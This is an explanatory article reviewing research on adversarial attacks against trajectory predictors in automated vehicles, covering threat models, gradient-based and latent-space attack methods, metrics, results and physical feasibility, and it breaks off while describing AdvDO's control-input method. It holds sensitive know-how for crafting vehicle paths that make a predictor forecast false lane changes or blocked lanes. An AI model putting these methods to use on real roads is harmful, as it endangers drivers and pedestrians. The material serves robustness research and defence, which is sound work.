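# Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction in automated vehicles

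## What does a trajectory predictor do, and where can it be attacked?

An automated vehicle has to choose its path several seconds in advance, so it must predict where the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it will be, a task called trajectory prediction. The predictor is usually a neural network that takes the recent positions of nearby road users, sometimes with a map, and returns their likely future positions. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to those inputs that makes the forecast wrong in a way that suits the attacker.

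Researchers first studied adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where changes too faint for a person to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to trajectory prediction and describes its attack as the first of its kind. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) followed with a method that accounts more closely for how real cars move. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) still describes even state-of-the-art predictors as highly vulnerable to mild changes in their input.

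The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle whose predictor is under attack. The adversarial vehicle is the car whose forecast the attacker tries to corrupt, and it may be moving or parked. An adversarial trajectory is a slightly altered path that causes a wrong forecast.

### From sensors to a planned path

Take a road with two lanes in the same direction, each 3.7 m wide. The ego vehicle is in the left lane. A second car is a little ahead on the right, travelling in the middle of its lane at a steady 10 m/s (36 km/h).

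The ego vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) detect the second car many times a second. The perception software turns each set of readings into a box with a position, a size and a heading. A tracker then links the boxes from successive moments into one continuous path for each road user. The predictor extends that path into the future, and the planner uses the forecast to choose the ego vehicle's own path. The planner slows the ego vehicle to let the second car in if the forecast shows it moving into the left lane, but carries on if the forecast shows it staying in the right lane.

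The predictor therefore works from a short list of coordinates, which an attacker on a real road can change only through the sensors and the tracker. Most experiments skip this step and directly alter the recorded coordinates in nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 urban driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that expert annotators marked the boxes twice per second and that several rounds of checking followed. A nuScenes track is therefore much cleaner than the output of a tracker in traffic. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough figure for the difference. It compared its predictor with older ones that ran on their own detections, and subtracted 22 to 24 cm from the older models' errors to allow for detection and tracking. Some attacks move the observed positions by no more than that, so success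 on clean tracks does not show whether an attack would still work when the positions come from a tracker.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the usual nuScenes setting the predictor receives 4 past positions of each road user and returns 12 future ones, at 2 Hz. That is about two seconds of history for a forecast of six seconds. In symbols, the predictor is a function

$$P = \Phi(H, I)$$

where *H* holds the past states of all road users in the scene, *I* is optional context such as a map, and *P* holds the forecast positions.

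Four points yield only three estimates of velocity and two of acceleration, and a small shift in one point changes all the estimates that depend on it. Suppose the second car drifts 0.2 m to the left just before the fourth observation. Its measured sideways speed is then 0.2 m per half second, or 0.4 m/s. A predictor that simply repeats the last step would continue this drift for six seconds and place the car 2.6 m from the centre of its lane, well over the line. Trained predictors are more sophisticated, but they also have to infer a driver's intention from the differences between a few points.

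Trajectron++, the model that turns up most often in this literature, shows what a trained predictor does with its input. One network summarises the car's own past states. A second summarises the neighbours that are close enough to influence it, and a third reads a patch of the map, rotated to match the car's heading. The model joins the three summaries and estimates how likely each of 25 broad behaviours is; one might correspond to a right turn, another to going straight on. For each behaviour *z* it then produces a distribution over control inputs, meaning the acceleration and steering that generate a vehicle's motion, and integrates these to get positions. The full forecast is a weighted sum,

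$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

with *x* the input and *y* the future path. The output can be a whole distribution, a set of sampled paths or only the most likely path. Zhang and colleagues keep only the path with the highest probability when they attack this model.

Four other predictors recur:

- GRIP++ (2019) takes positions and headings, represents the interactions between road users as a graph, and returns a single path for each.
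- FQA (2020), short for fuzzy query attention, takes positions alone and also returns a single path. According to Zhang and colleagues it relies mainly on the last two positions, which puts it close to the crude predictor above.
- AgentFormer (2021) is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the state of one road user at one moment can directly affect the state of another at a later moment.
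- ADAPT (2023) forecasts all the road users in a scene jointly.

None of these models is new, and even recent evidence is often about models that are six or seven years old. For example, *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) still uses Trajectron++ and GRIP++ in its experiments.

The datasets differ in how much history they supply and how far ahead the model must look. Zhang and colleagues used these three:

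| Dataset | Traffic | Past points | Future points | Rate | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | urban | 4 (2 s) | 12 (6 s) | 2 Hz | yes |
| Apolloscape | urban | 6 (3 s) | 6 (3 s) | 2 Hz | no |
| NGSIM | highway | 15 (3 s) | 25 (5 s) | 5 Hz | no |

Other benchmarks are harder. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge provides one second of history and requires a forecast of the next eight. Errors grow with the length of the forecast, so comparing errors in metres across datasets means little.

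### Measuring a wrong forecast

Write $p_k$ for the forecast position at future step *k*, $s_k$ for the true position and *T* for the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert p_k - s_k \rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_T - s_T \rVert$$

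Neither measure records direction. A forecast that is 2 m too far to the left may produce an emergency stop, while one that is 2 m too far to the right, towards the kerb, may produce nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore added directional deviation:

$$D_r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} (p_k - s_k)\cdot r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is a unit vector pointing left, right, forward or backward relative to the true direction of travel at step *k*. The dot product keeps only the part of the error in that direction. Left and right deviations have opposite signs, so errors on opposite sides at different steps cancel out.

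If the second car in the example returns to the middle of its lane after its 0.2 m drift and continues straight, the crude forecast misses by 0.4 m at the first step and 2.6 m at the twelfth. The ADE is 1.5 m, the FDE 2.6 m, the leftward deviation 1.5 m, and the rightward deviation −1.5 m. The front and rear deviations are zero.

Two further measures count failures instead of averaging distances. One is the miss rate, the share of cases in which no forecast stays close enough to the true path. For a predictor that returns several paths, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020) finds the largest error along each path and records a miss if the smallest of these errors is at least a distance *d*. *GC-GAT* (2025) reports that *d* is 2 m on nuScenes, so the forecast in the example is a miss. Waymo's rule instead checks one moment at a time, sets separate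 limits for sideways and lengthwise error, and halves those limits for slow road users.

The off-road rate also has more than one definition. In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention*, it is the fraction of forecast paths that leave the drivable area. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (Deo and Trivedi, 2020) uses the fraction of forecast points that fall outside it. A 12-point path with only its last point off the road scores 1 under the first definition and 1/12 under the second. The false lane change in the example scores zero under both, because the left lane is drivable.

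When a predictor returns several paths, benchmarks commonly score only the best of the *K* most probable ones, using metrics called minADE and minFDE, so that the model is not penalised for reasonable alternatives. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives *K* = 1 and *K* = 6 as the usual choices. This scoring can hide the damage from an attack. If a predictor under attack rates the false lane change as most likely but still lists "straight on" among its six paths, the best-of-six error stays near zero, even though a planner that follows the top forecast would brake.

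The clean error, which is the error on inputs nobody has tampered with, also varies widely between papers. For Trajectron++ without a map on nuScenes, Cao and colleagues report a clean ADE of 2.10 m, Li and colleagues 3.84 m, and Zhang and colleagues 5.31 m. Cao and colleagues used all 150 validation scenes, while the other two groups drew 100 scenarios at random. Differences in training runs and in the treatment of multiple paths may also explain some of the gap. Because clean errors differ this much, an error under attack is meaningful only alongside the clean error from the same experiment.

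Zhang and colleagues propose that a deviation matters on the road when its average exceeds half a lane width, about 1.85 m in their datasets. A car in the middle of its lane is that far from the line, so with a larger average deviation the last forecast point probably lies in another lane, and the planner may make a different decision. A smaller average can also matter if the forecast drifts steadily, because the final deviation is then almost twice the average. In the example the average is only 1.5 m, yet the forecast ends in the ego vehicle's lane. In one of their case studies, an average of 1.27 m was enough to make the planner brake hard.

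The argument also applies only to sideways deviations. Along the road, a car moving at 10 m/s covers 1.85 m in less than a fifth of a second. Li and colleagues set separate thresholds of 2 m sideways and 3 m lengthwise, for this or a similar reason. All these distances are proxies for consequences that the experimenters have not measured, and whether the ego vehicle reacts depends on its position and its planner.

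### What the attacker knows and what the attacker controls

Two questions define a threat model for these attacks, and they are independent of each other. One is how much the attacker knows about the predictor. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, sort attacks on classifiers in this way, and the same levels apply to forecasting:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to move each observed position to increase the error fastest.
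- In a score-based black-box attack the attacker submits tracks and reads the numerical forecasts that come back.
- In a decision-based black-box attack the attacker learns only whether each input achieved its aim, yes or no.
- In a transfer attack the attacker never queries the target. They compute the adversarial trajectory on another model and hope that it works on this one too.

Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access to the predictor, which seems unlikely for a commercial vehicle. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. On this reasoning, a white-box test estimates the worst case, which a defender needs to know.

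The decision-based level fits forecasting less naturally than classification because a predictor returns coordinates, whereas a classifier can return only a label. Li and colleagues get a yes-or-no answer by checking whether the forecast deviates from the true future trajectory by more than a threshold. Their search uses only that answer, but computing it requires the coordinates. On a road, an attacker would need a substitute signal, such as whether the ego vehicle brakes.

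An attacker's knowledge of the scene matters as well as their knowledge of the model. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the past and future paths of everyone in the scene. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker has to guess the future paths before setting off. They argue that the guess doesn't need to be good, because the effect depends mostly on the adversarial vehicle's own path.

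Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. In the original scenario, the attacker drives one car, the adversarial vehicle, along a path computed in advance, perhaps under software control. An attacker could also place objects near a car, which may be parked, so that the perception software gets the car's position or outline slightly wrong and the tracker reports motion that never happened. An attacker with access to the map could corrupt the context that the predictor combines with the tracks. The training data could also be poisoned long before the vehicle reaches the road. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists such poisoning among the threats to machines that act in the physical world and warns that it can lead to unsafe trajectories.

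Any level of knowledge about the model can be combined with any kind of control. For example, an attacker who knows every parameter of the model may still be able to move only one car, while an attacker who poisons a dataset may never query the finished model. The attacks by Zhang et al., Cao et al., and Li, Yan et al. assume very different levels of access, but all three alter the path of a car.

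### What the attacker wants

An attacker's simplest aim is to increase the prediction error, measured by ADE or FDE, in whichever direction is easiest. This aim suits a test of accuracy, but much of the error may be harmless to the ego vehicle.

A false manoeuvre is a more specific goal. The attacker pushes the forecast in one direction so that a car going straight appears to be changing lanes, or a car at constant speed appears to be braking. Li and colleagues call this intention misclassification, and directional deviation is its natural measure. A chosen forecast is more specific still, because the attacker picks the future path the predictor should output and searches for an input that produces it. Kaiyuan Tan, Jun Wang and Yiannis Kantaros published an attack of this type in 2023.

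Attackers can also define their goal in terms of the ego vehicle's safety. In a false positive collision, the predictor forecasts a collision that is not coming, which will probably make the ego vehicle brake needlessly and put it at risk from the traffic behind. In a false negative collision, the predictor fails to forecast a collision that is coming, so the planner has no reason to brake or swerve. The same 2 m error can produce either outcome or neither, depending on where the two vehicles are.

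Predictors account for how road users affect each other, so an adversarial vehicle that alters its path can change both its own forecast and the forecast for a third car that did nothing unusual. Cao and colleagues measure the two effects separately and find that the indirect effect, on the third car, is weaker.

### How this differs from fooling an image classifier

A trajectory gives an attacker far fewer values to adjust than an image does. The recent path of one car in the nuScenes dataset has eight, two coordinates at each of four moments, while a camera frame of 1,600 by 900 pixels from the same dataset has over four million. A car must also be able to drive the altered path, with physically possible speeds, accelerations and curves, whereas changes to an image only have to be hard to notice. At 2 Hz with four past points, each position enters four successive forecasts, and the attacker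 cannot change it between them.

A trajectory predictor's output also differs from a classifier's. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, and Yan and Yin define an untargeted attack as one that produces any wrong label and a targeted attack as one that produces a particular wrong label. A forecast is a set of continuous coordinates that is always wrong by some amount, so researchers have to choose how much additional error counts as a successful attack, and the success rate depends on that choice.

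The hardest difference is that altering a predictor's input can change the right answer. A picture of a stop sign with a few altered pixels still shows a stop sign, but a car that has moved 0.8 m to the left in the last second may really be changing lanes, so forecasting a lane change would be good prediction. Cao and colleagues point out that large alterations leave it unclear whether the predictor failed or the meaning of the path changed. The usual remedy is a perturbation bound, the largest distance by which an attack may move any observed position. Zhang and colleagues set it at 1 m by default, since a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m to spare on each side. That keeps the car inside its lane, but a careful human driver who saw it move a metre towards the line might well expect a lane change too.

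## How is an attack computed when the model is fully known?

### A predictor simple enough to attack by hand

Take again the crude predictor that repeats a car's last step. Write $s_0$ for the latest observed position and $s_{-1}$ for the one before it. The forecast for step *k* is then

$$p_k = s_0 + k\,(s_0 - s_{-1})$$

Suppose the car is driving straight, and an attacker shifts $s_0$ left by *d* and $s_{-1}$ right by *d*. The predictor then computes a sideways step of 2*d*, although the car made none. It repeats this step from a starting point already *d* too far left, so the error at step *k* is (2*k* + 1)*d*.

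With *d* = 0.2 m, the error grows from 0.6 m at the first step to 2.6 m at the sixth, with an average of 1.6 m. Six steps cover the three-second prediction horizon of the Apolloscape dataset. The forecast ends in the neighbouring lane, although neither observed position moved by more than 20 cm.

The formula does not include time, so at 10 Hz instead of 2 Hz, the same two shifts would produce the same 2.6 m error only 0.6 seconds ahead. This is because a given shift over a shorter interval implies a higher speed.

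The choice of shifts was not a guess. If $x_0$ and $x_{-1}$ are the sideways shifts of the two points, the average leftward error over six steps is

$$\bar{e} = 4.5\,x_0 - 3.5\,x_{-1}$$

The coefficients 4.5 and −3.5 are the gradient, which gives the change in the error per metre of movement in each point. If no point may move more than *d*, the best attack moves each one by the full *d* in the direction of its coefficient's sign. The error is then *d* times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, or 8*d*. Older positions have a coefficient of zero, so moving them does not change the error.

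A neural network has a gradient too, but it changes as the points move. The attacker therefore has to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again.

### Projected gradient descent

This loop, with a correction after each step to keep the path within set limits, is called projected gradient descent. It is the standard white-box method in this field. Yan and Yin noted in 2025 that many studies still assumed white-box access.

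Zhang and colleagues start by choosing what to maximise. Their objective is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} f(P_\alpha, F_\alpha)$$

where $P_\alpha$ is a forecast, $F_\alpha$ the true future, and *N* the number of consecutive forecasts that the attack must spoil. The function *f* is one of six error measures: ADE, FDE, or the directional deviation to the left, right, front or rear. The minus sign is there because the algorithm minimises. The main experiment uses *N* = 1, a single forecast.

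The attack then runs as follows:

1. Draw a small random perturbation Δ, a list of shifts for the car's past positions.
2. Scale Δ back until the altered path meets every limit.
3. Add it to the recorded path, run the predictor and compute *L*.
4. Compute the gradient of *L* with respect to each shift, and move Δ a small distance in the direction that lowers *L*.
5. Repeat from step 2, up to 100 times, and keep the best perturbation.

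Step 4 uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the size of each move to the gradients computed so far.

Step 2 requires that no position move more than 1 m and that speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) stay within three standard deviations of their mean in the dataset, with separate limits for motion along the road and across it. The check includes three unaltered points before and after the altered stretch, which rules out a sudden jump where altered and unaltered points meet.

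If a path breaks a limit, Zhang and colleagues multiply the whole perturbation by the largest number θ between 0 and 1 that makes it legal:

$$\max\ \theta \quad \text{such that } H + \theta\Delta \text{ meets all limits}$$

with *H* the recorded path. The hand-made attack above shows how much this can matter. Its car swings from the centre to 0.2 m right, then 0.2 m left, then back to the centre, in steps of half a second. Simple differences between the points give a peak sideways acceleration of 2.4 m/s² and a peak sideways jerk of 9.6 m/s³. The Apolloscape limits are about 1.9 and 3.2, so jerk is the tighter constraint and θ comes out at 0.33. The legal version moves each point by less than 7 cm, and the average error falls from 1.6 m to about 0.5 m.

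Scaling back is a shortcut. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, give the textbook form, in which the correction picks the nearest permitted perturbation:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta - \eta\,\nabla L, \qquad \Delta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{v \in C} \lVert v - \hat{\Delta} \rVert$$

Here η is the step size and *C* is the set of permitted perturbations. If one point has moved 1.2 m and the rest 0.3 m, the textbook correction reduces only the 1.2 m shift, while a single θ reduces every shift by a sixth. Zhang and colleagues' procedure may therefore miss stronger attacks that their limits allow.

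### What the attack did to nine model and dataset pairs

Zhang and colleagues attacked GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes, using 100 randomly chosen scenes from each dataset. They tested Trajectron++ on nuScenes with and without its map, for a total of ten configurations, and ran a separate attack for each of the six error measures.

On average, the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 m, half a lane width. That share appears to combine deviations along the road, which averaged 3.84 m, with deviations across it, which averaged 2.03 m. The share of attacks that pushed a forecast sideways by more than half a lane is therefore probably lower.

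The averages also conceal a wide spread:

| Predictor | Dataset | Clean ADE (m) | ADE under attack (m) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 1.97 | 7.14 | 262% |
| GRIP++ | NGSIM | 7.29 | 9.24 | 27% |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 5.46 | 8.32 | 52% |
| FQA | Apolloscape | 2.37 | 5.64 | 138% |
| FQA | NGSIM | 5.44 | 7.05 | 30% |
| FQA | nuScenes | 5.28 | 7.83 | 48% |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.31 | 7.11 | 443% |
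| Trajectron++ | NGSIM | 2.31 | 9.64 | 317% |
| Trajectron++, no map | nuScenes | 5.31 | 8.73 | 64% |
| Trajectron++, with map | nuScenes | 2.69 | 6.81 | 153% |

In half of the configurations, the error rose by less than two thirds. The largest percentage increases occurred in models with a small clean error, where a few extra metres multiply the error several times. Results are also not directly comparable across datasets, because the limits on the attacker are derived from each dataset. The attacker may accelerate along the road at up to 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, but only 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM.

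Cao and colleagues ran the same attack on nuScenes and got much smaller rises in ADE, between 21% and 35%, for AgentFormer and Trajectron++ with and without maps. They allowed 30 gradient steps instead of 100, used more scenes, and started with a more accurate Trajectron++. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The effect almost vanished when they replaced the statistical limits with those of real vehicles, so the most serious doubt about the 2022 figures is whether the attacks are physically realistic.

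Schumann and colleagues found a similar result in 2025 when they used Zhang and colleagues' attack against Trajectron++ on left turns recorded at 10 Hz in a driving simulator. The attack raised the ADE from 0.115 m to 3.073 m over a forecast of just 1.2 seconds, but the altered paths required accelerations that no car can reach.

### Smaller shifts and longer attacks

A shift of a metre is easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Apolloscape with tighter perturbation bounds. With the default bound of 1 m, the attack raised ADE by 239% and FDE by 206%, and 53.6% of deviations exceeded 1.85 m. With a bound of 0.2 m, it raised ADE by 86% and FDE by 80%, and 27% of deviations exceeded 1.85 m.

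With the 0.2 m bound, the average sideways deviation was 1.31 m, not far below the 1.6 m that the same bound produces in the straight-line predictor when acceleration is unlimited. So the trained networks magnified a small sideways shift several times, much as that crude predictor does.

They also tested attacks that had to keep six forecasts in a row wrong, over three seconds. This is closer to what a real attacker needs, since a planner may recover from a single bad forecast half a second later. ADE rose by 142% and FDE by 127%. The average deviation was 0.95 m sideways and 1.55 m along the road, and only 22% of deviations exceeded 1.85 m.

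The straight-line predictor shows why a sustained attack is harder. To push one forecast to the left, the attacker wants the newest point far left and the one before it far right. Half a second later the newest point has become the one before, and now it should be far right, but the car has already driven through it. Over six consecutive forecasts, the total of the average leftward errors, measured from the original path, is

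$$\sum_{t=0}^{5} x_t + 3.5\,(x_5 - x_{-1})$$

All the intermediate sideways steps cancel. If each shift is at most *d*, the total cannot exceed 13*d*, or about 2.2*d* per forecast, compared with 8*d* when only one forecast has to be wrong. The car can fake a sideways speed only briefly, because keeping it up would take the car out of its lane. Trained networks can also respond to other patterns, such as a change in acceleration, and the attack's effect on them fell by less than this in Zhang and colleagues' test.

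### What makes a predictor easier to mislead

Low error on clean data offers little protection against attack. Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three models on Apolloscape and NGSIM, but under attack it was less accurate than FQA on both. The reversal was even sharper in 2026, when Schumann and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and ADAPT on rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. Their white-box method alters a car's control inputs and allows positions to shift by 0.25 m. It raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 0.116 m to 4.989 m. ADAPT's ADE was nearly five times as high before the attack, at 0.537 m, but rose only to 0.655 m.

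On the simulated left turns, with the same bound, ADAPT's error grew more than that of Trajectron++, from 1.169 m to 1.867 m compared with 0.473 m to 0.663 m. ADAPT therefore can't be assumed to be a robust design. A predictor's vulnerability depends on its training data and where it is used, as well as its architecture, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another.

Zhang and colleagues attribute FQA's relative resistance to its dependence on the last two positions, since an attacker gains little by moving the others. Trajectron++ responds to changes anywhere in the path, so an attacker has more positions worth changing.

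This explanation is incomplete, because the straight-line predictor also depends on two positions and is very easy to mislead. A predictor that instead fits a straight line through all six past positions by least squares and extends that line has six non-zero gradient entries rather than two, but they are small. A bound of 0.2 m can then produce an average error of only 0.62 m, compared with 1.6 m, although this predictor responds more slowly to a real lane change. The error an attack can produce depends on the total size of the gradient, which a longer history can raise or lower.

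Several studies suggest that trained networks give the newest positions most of the weight. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) measured how strongly each past step influenced pedestrian models' forecasts and found that the models relied heavily on the latest step. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared models given one, two or eight past steps. The full history improved Trajectron++'s average error by as little as 0.4 cm, although AgentFormer did much worse with a single step. These findings do not contradict Zhang and colleagues' account of Trajectron++, because a model can be sensitive to old positions even if they do not improve its accuracy.

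Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence for cars. They ran their attack once with the car's oldest state fixed and once with its current state fixed. For Trajectron++ with a map, the attack added 1.32 m to the ADE when the attacker could alter the current state and 0.60 m when they could not. For AgentFormer with a map, the figures were 1.56 m and 0.40 m.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving predictors a map as an additional input, because an attacker who controls one car cannot change it. In their results, adding a map to Trajectron++ lowered the average displacement error (ADE) by 49% on clean inputs and 22% under attack. But the attack increased the ADE by 4.12 m with the map and only 3.42 m without it. The largest leftward deviation the attack achieved averaged 2.1 m for both models.

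Later evidence is more favourable to maps. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the attack added slightly less error to the versions with maps. Li and colleagues' attack, which needs no gradients, succeeded in 41% of attempts against Trajectron++ with a map and 78% without one. Maps clearly improve the final forecast and probably make some attacks harder. They are less likely to prevent a false lane-change forecast, because the neighbouring lane is a valid place for a car to go.

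Zhang and colleagues found that traffic density did not affect the prediction error under attack when they removed half and then all of the other road users from the Apolloscape scenes. In a related test on 75 scenes with GRIP++, the attacker had to guess where the other road users would be over the next three seconds, and the resulting errors were 95% as large as when the attacker knew those future positions.

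The driver's manoeuvre affected the ADE more than the traffic did. In scenes with an average acceleration above 1 m/s², typically turns at junctions and stops at stop lines, the ADE was 31% higher even without an attack and 20% higher with one.

### Forcing a chosen forecast

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2022) adapts the method to an attacker who wants the predictor to produce a particular forecast. In the paper's example, the attacker's car drives normally while the predictor in another car forecasts that the attacker's car will accelerate and cut into the gap ahead.

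The change to the method is mostly a change of objective. If $Y_m$ is the desired position at future step *m* and $P_m$ the forecast, the attack minimises

$$J = \sum_{m} w_m \lVert P_m - Y_m \rVert$$

The weights $w_m$ add up to 1 and increase with *m*, because the attacker usually cares more about the forecast's endpoint than the path to it. Tan and colleagues keep Zhang and colleagues' limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, but they scale back the perturbation at each point by its own factor, so one point that breaks a limit no longer shrinks the whole perturbation.

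They tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without maps on 100 scenes each from Apolloscape and nuScenes. The average distance between the chosen paths and the true future ranged from 0.94 m to 2.70 m. After 100 steps, the forecasts were 0.03 m to 0.28 m from the chosen paths by the weighted measure *J*. Without an attack, the models' errors were 0.013 m to 0.45 m, a small fraction of what Zhang and colleagues report for the same models and datasets, so the distances in the two papers are not comparable.

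Tan and colleagues added random noise to each point of ordinary and adversarial trajectories. The noise was up to 2% of the distance between successive points, or 10 cm for a car at 10 m/s. With noise added to ordinary paths, the forecasts were more than a metre from the target, so random deviations did not reproduce the attack's effect. With noise added to adversarial trajectories, the forecasts were within 0.10 m to 0.51 m of the target, so an attacker who strays a few centimetres from the planned path may still succeed.

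A practical obstacle is that computing an adversarial trajectory takes far longer than the two or three seconds of driving it covers. One trajectory took 13 to 19 seconds for GRIP++ and about two and a half minutes for Trajectron++. Stopping after 10 steps cut the time to between 4 and 39 seconds but reduced precision. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare a library of trajectories in advance, but they did not test whether a stored trajectory works in a new scene.

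The choice of target is also limited. When the target forecast was much faster than the car's actual speed, the attack failed unless the physical limits were loosened. Schumann and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper that targeted attacks often leave a narrower range of outcomes than other attacks. They tried to create false positive collisions by adjusting a car's past positions to bring its forecast as close as possible to the ego vehicle's future path. Even without physical limits, the share of forecasts that ended in a collision rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%.

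Tan and colleagues also tested traffic density, on 20 Apolloscape scenes, and their result differed from that of Zhang and colleagues. Forecasts landed closer to the target with all road users present than with only two (0.22 m versus 0.33 m away for GRIP++, and 0.03 m versus 0.10 m for Trajectron++). The differences are about 10 cm and the sample is small, and Tan and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to their set-up.

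### Searching a model's latent space

The attacks described so far adjust coordinates or control inputs and rely on explicit limits to keep the path plausible. In *EL-Attack* (2025), Bai, Tian and colleagues tried to build plausibility into the search itself. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a path into a short code and then reconstructs the path from it. The possible codes make up the network's latent space. Because the network learns from real driving, a modest change to a code should produce a path that still resembles real driving.

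The autoencoder's code has three parts. One number represents the time gap between vehicles passing a point, which depends on their speed and following distance. Three more represent the intention to go straight, left or right, and the rest of the code captures everything else. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to recognise codes that do not follow the expected statistical distribution, which pushes the autoencoder to produce codes that do.

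The attack by Bai and colleagues aims to produce a forecast that blocks the ego vehicle's path. They add noise to the code, shift its steering part towards the ego vehicle, and decode the result. The amount of noise depends on the adversarial vehicle's speed and its distance from the ego vehicle. The training objective rewards forecasts that come close to a point on the lane's centreline ahead of the ego vehicle, with more weight on the near future. They call the area around this point the interaction risk field.

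They trained the system on the Argoverse driving dataset using the gradients of one predictor, VectorNet, and ran 250 tests. They report success rates of 89.2% against VectorNet, 87.6% against another predictor, TNT, and 41.6% against Traj-LLM, which builds on a large language model. Because the training used only VectorNet, the other two results seem to measure how well the attack transfers to new models more than its white-box strength.

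The size of the attack's effect is unclear from these figures, because the paper does not define a successful attack or give the errors of VectorNet and TNT without an attack. The comparison with earlier attacks is even weaker, because three of the six pairs of ADE and FDE listed for those attacks exactly match figures that Cao and colleagues published for different predictors on a different dataset.

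Bai and colleagues also ran TNT in a real test vehicle facing simulated attackers, on a curve, a straight road and two kinds of junction. On the straight road, the predictor forecast something like a U-turn, and the vehicle made an emergency stop. They describe one outcome for each type of road but don't say how many attempts each took.

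## Could a real car drive the attack trajectories?

An attacker on a road can only use a path that a car can follow. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues set their statistical limits on motion and checked by hand that the values were physically reasonable. Later studies found that no real car could follow some of the resulting paths, even with these limits. This is partly because the datasets record few positions per second.

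### Why two positions per second hide impossible motion

Take the sideways swing from the hand-made attack again. A car in the middle of its lane moves 0.2 m to the right, then to 0.2 m left of the middle, then back to the middle. The usual estimate of acceleration from three successive positions, a time Δ*t* apart, is

$$a_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

At the point furthest to the right, the three positions are 0, −0.2 and +0.2, so the numerator is 0.6 m. The acceleration is 0.6/Δ*t*², which is 2.4 m/s² at 2 Hz, 15 m/s² at 5 Hz and 60 m/s² at 10 Hz. Cao and colleagues put the maximum for a top-tier sports car at about 10 m/s², so a car could follow the same four positions in a brisk swerve at 2 Hz but could not follow them at 10 Hz.

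Even the 2 Hz figure is only a minimum for the peak acceleration. The formula gives a weighted average of the true acceleration over the second between the outer two positions, so the peak must be at least that high. If the car follows a sine wave through the four points, its acceleration peaks at 4.1 m/s². A check at 2 Hz cannot detect this peak because it uses only the positions at those points.

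Limits taken from a dataset also inherit the dataset's errors. Cao and colleagues found that the maximum acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², twice what the sports car can manage, so errors in the recorded positions are the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues used the standard deviation instead of the maximum to set their limit, but position errors increase that too.

A limit on sideways acceleration also allows impossibly tight turns at low speed. A car travelling at speed *v* on a path of curvature κ (one divided by the radius of the turn) has a sideways acceleration of *v*²κ. At 1 m/s, the Apolloscape limit of about 1.9 m/s² permits a curvature of 1.9 per metre, or a turn radius of about half a metre, which is tighter than any ordinary car can steer. Cao and colleagues show a path from Zhang and colleagues' attack that turns nearly 90 degrees within a very short distance.

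### Perturbing control inputs instead of positions

*AdvDO* avoids these problems by changing the car's control inputs, its acceleration and path curvature, and calculating the positions from them. For the calculation Cao and colleagues use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one steered front wheel and one rear wheel that roll without slipping. Over one time step Δ*t*, the speed *v*, the heading θ and the position (*x*, *y*) change by

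$$\delta v = a\,\Delta t \qquad\qquad \delta\theta = \kappa v\,\Delta t$$

$$\delta x = v\,\Delta t\,\cos\theta \qquad\qquad \delta y = v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta$$

A car in this model has to turn before it can move sideways, and the change in heading affects every later position. At 10 m/s, for example, an extra curvature of 0.01 per metre for half a second turns the car by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). The car has moved only about 12 cm sideways by then, but it continues to drift at 0.5 m/s until the driver steers back.

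The model is accurate only for short time steps, so the attack begins by filling in the gaps between the recorded positions:

1. Draw straight lines between the recorded positions and place extra points along them.
2. Run the bicycle model backwards to find the control inputs that would produce this denser path.
3. Adjust the control inputs until the path passes close to the recorded positions and stays within the limits of a real vehicle. This step is necessary because a path made of straight lines changes direction abruptly at every recorded point.
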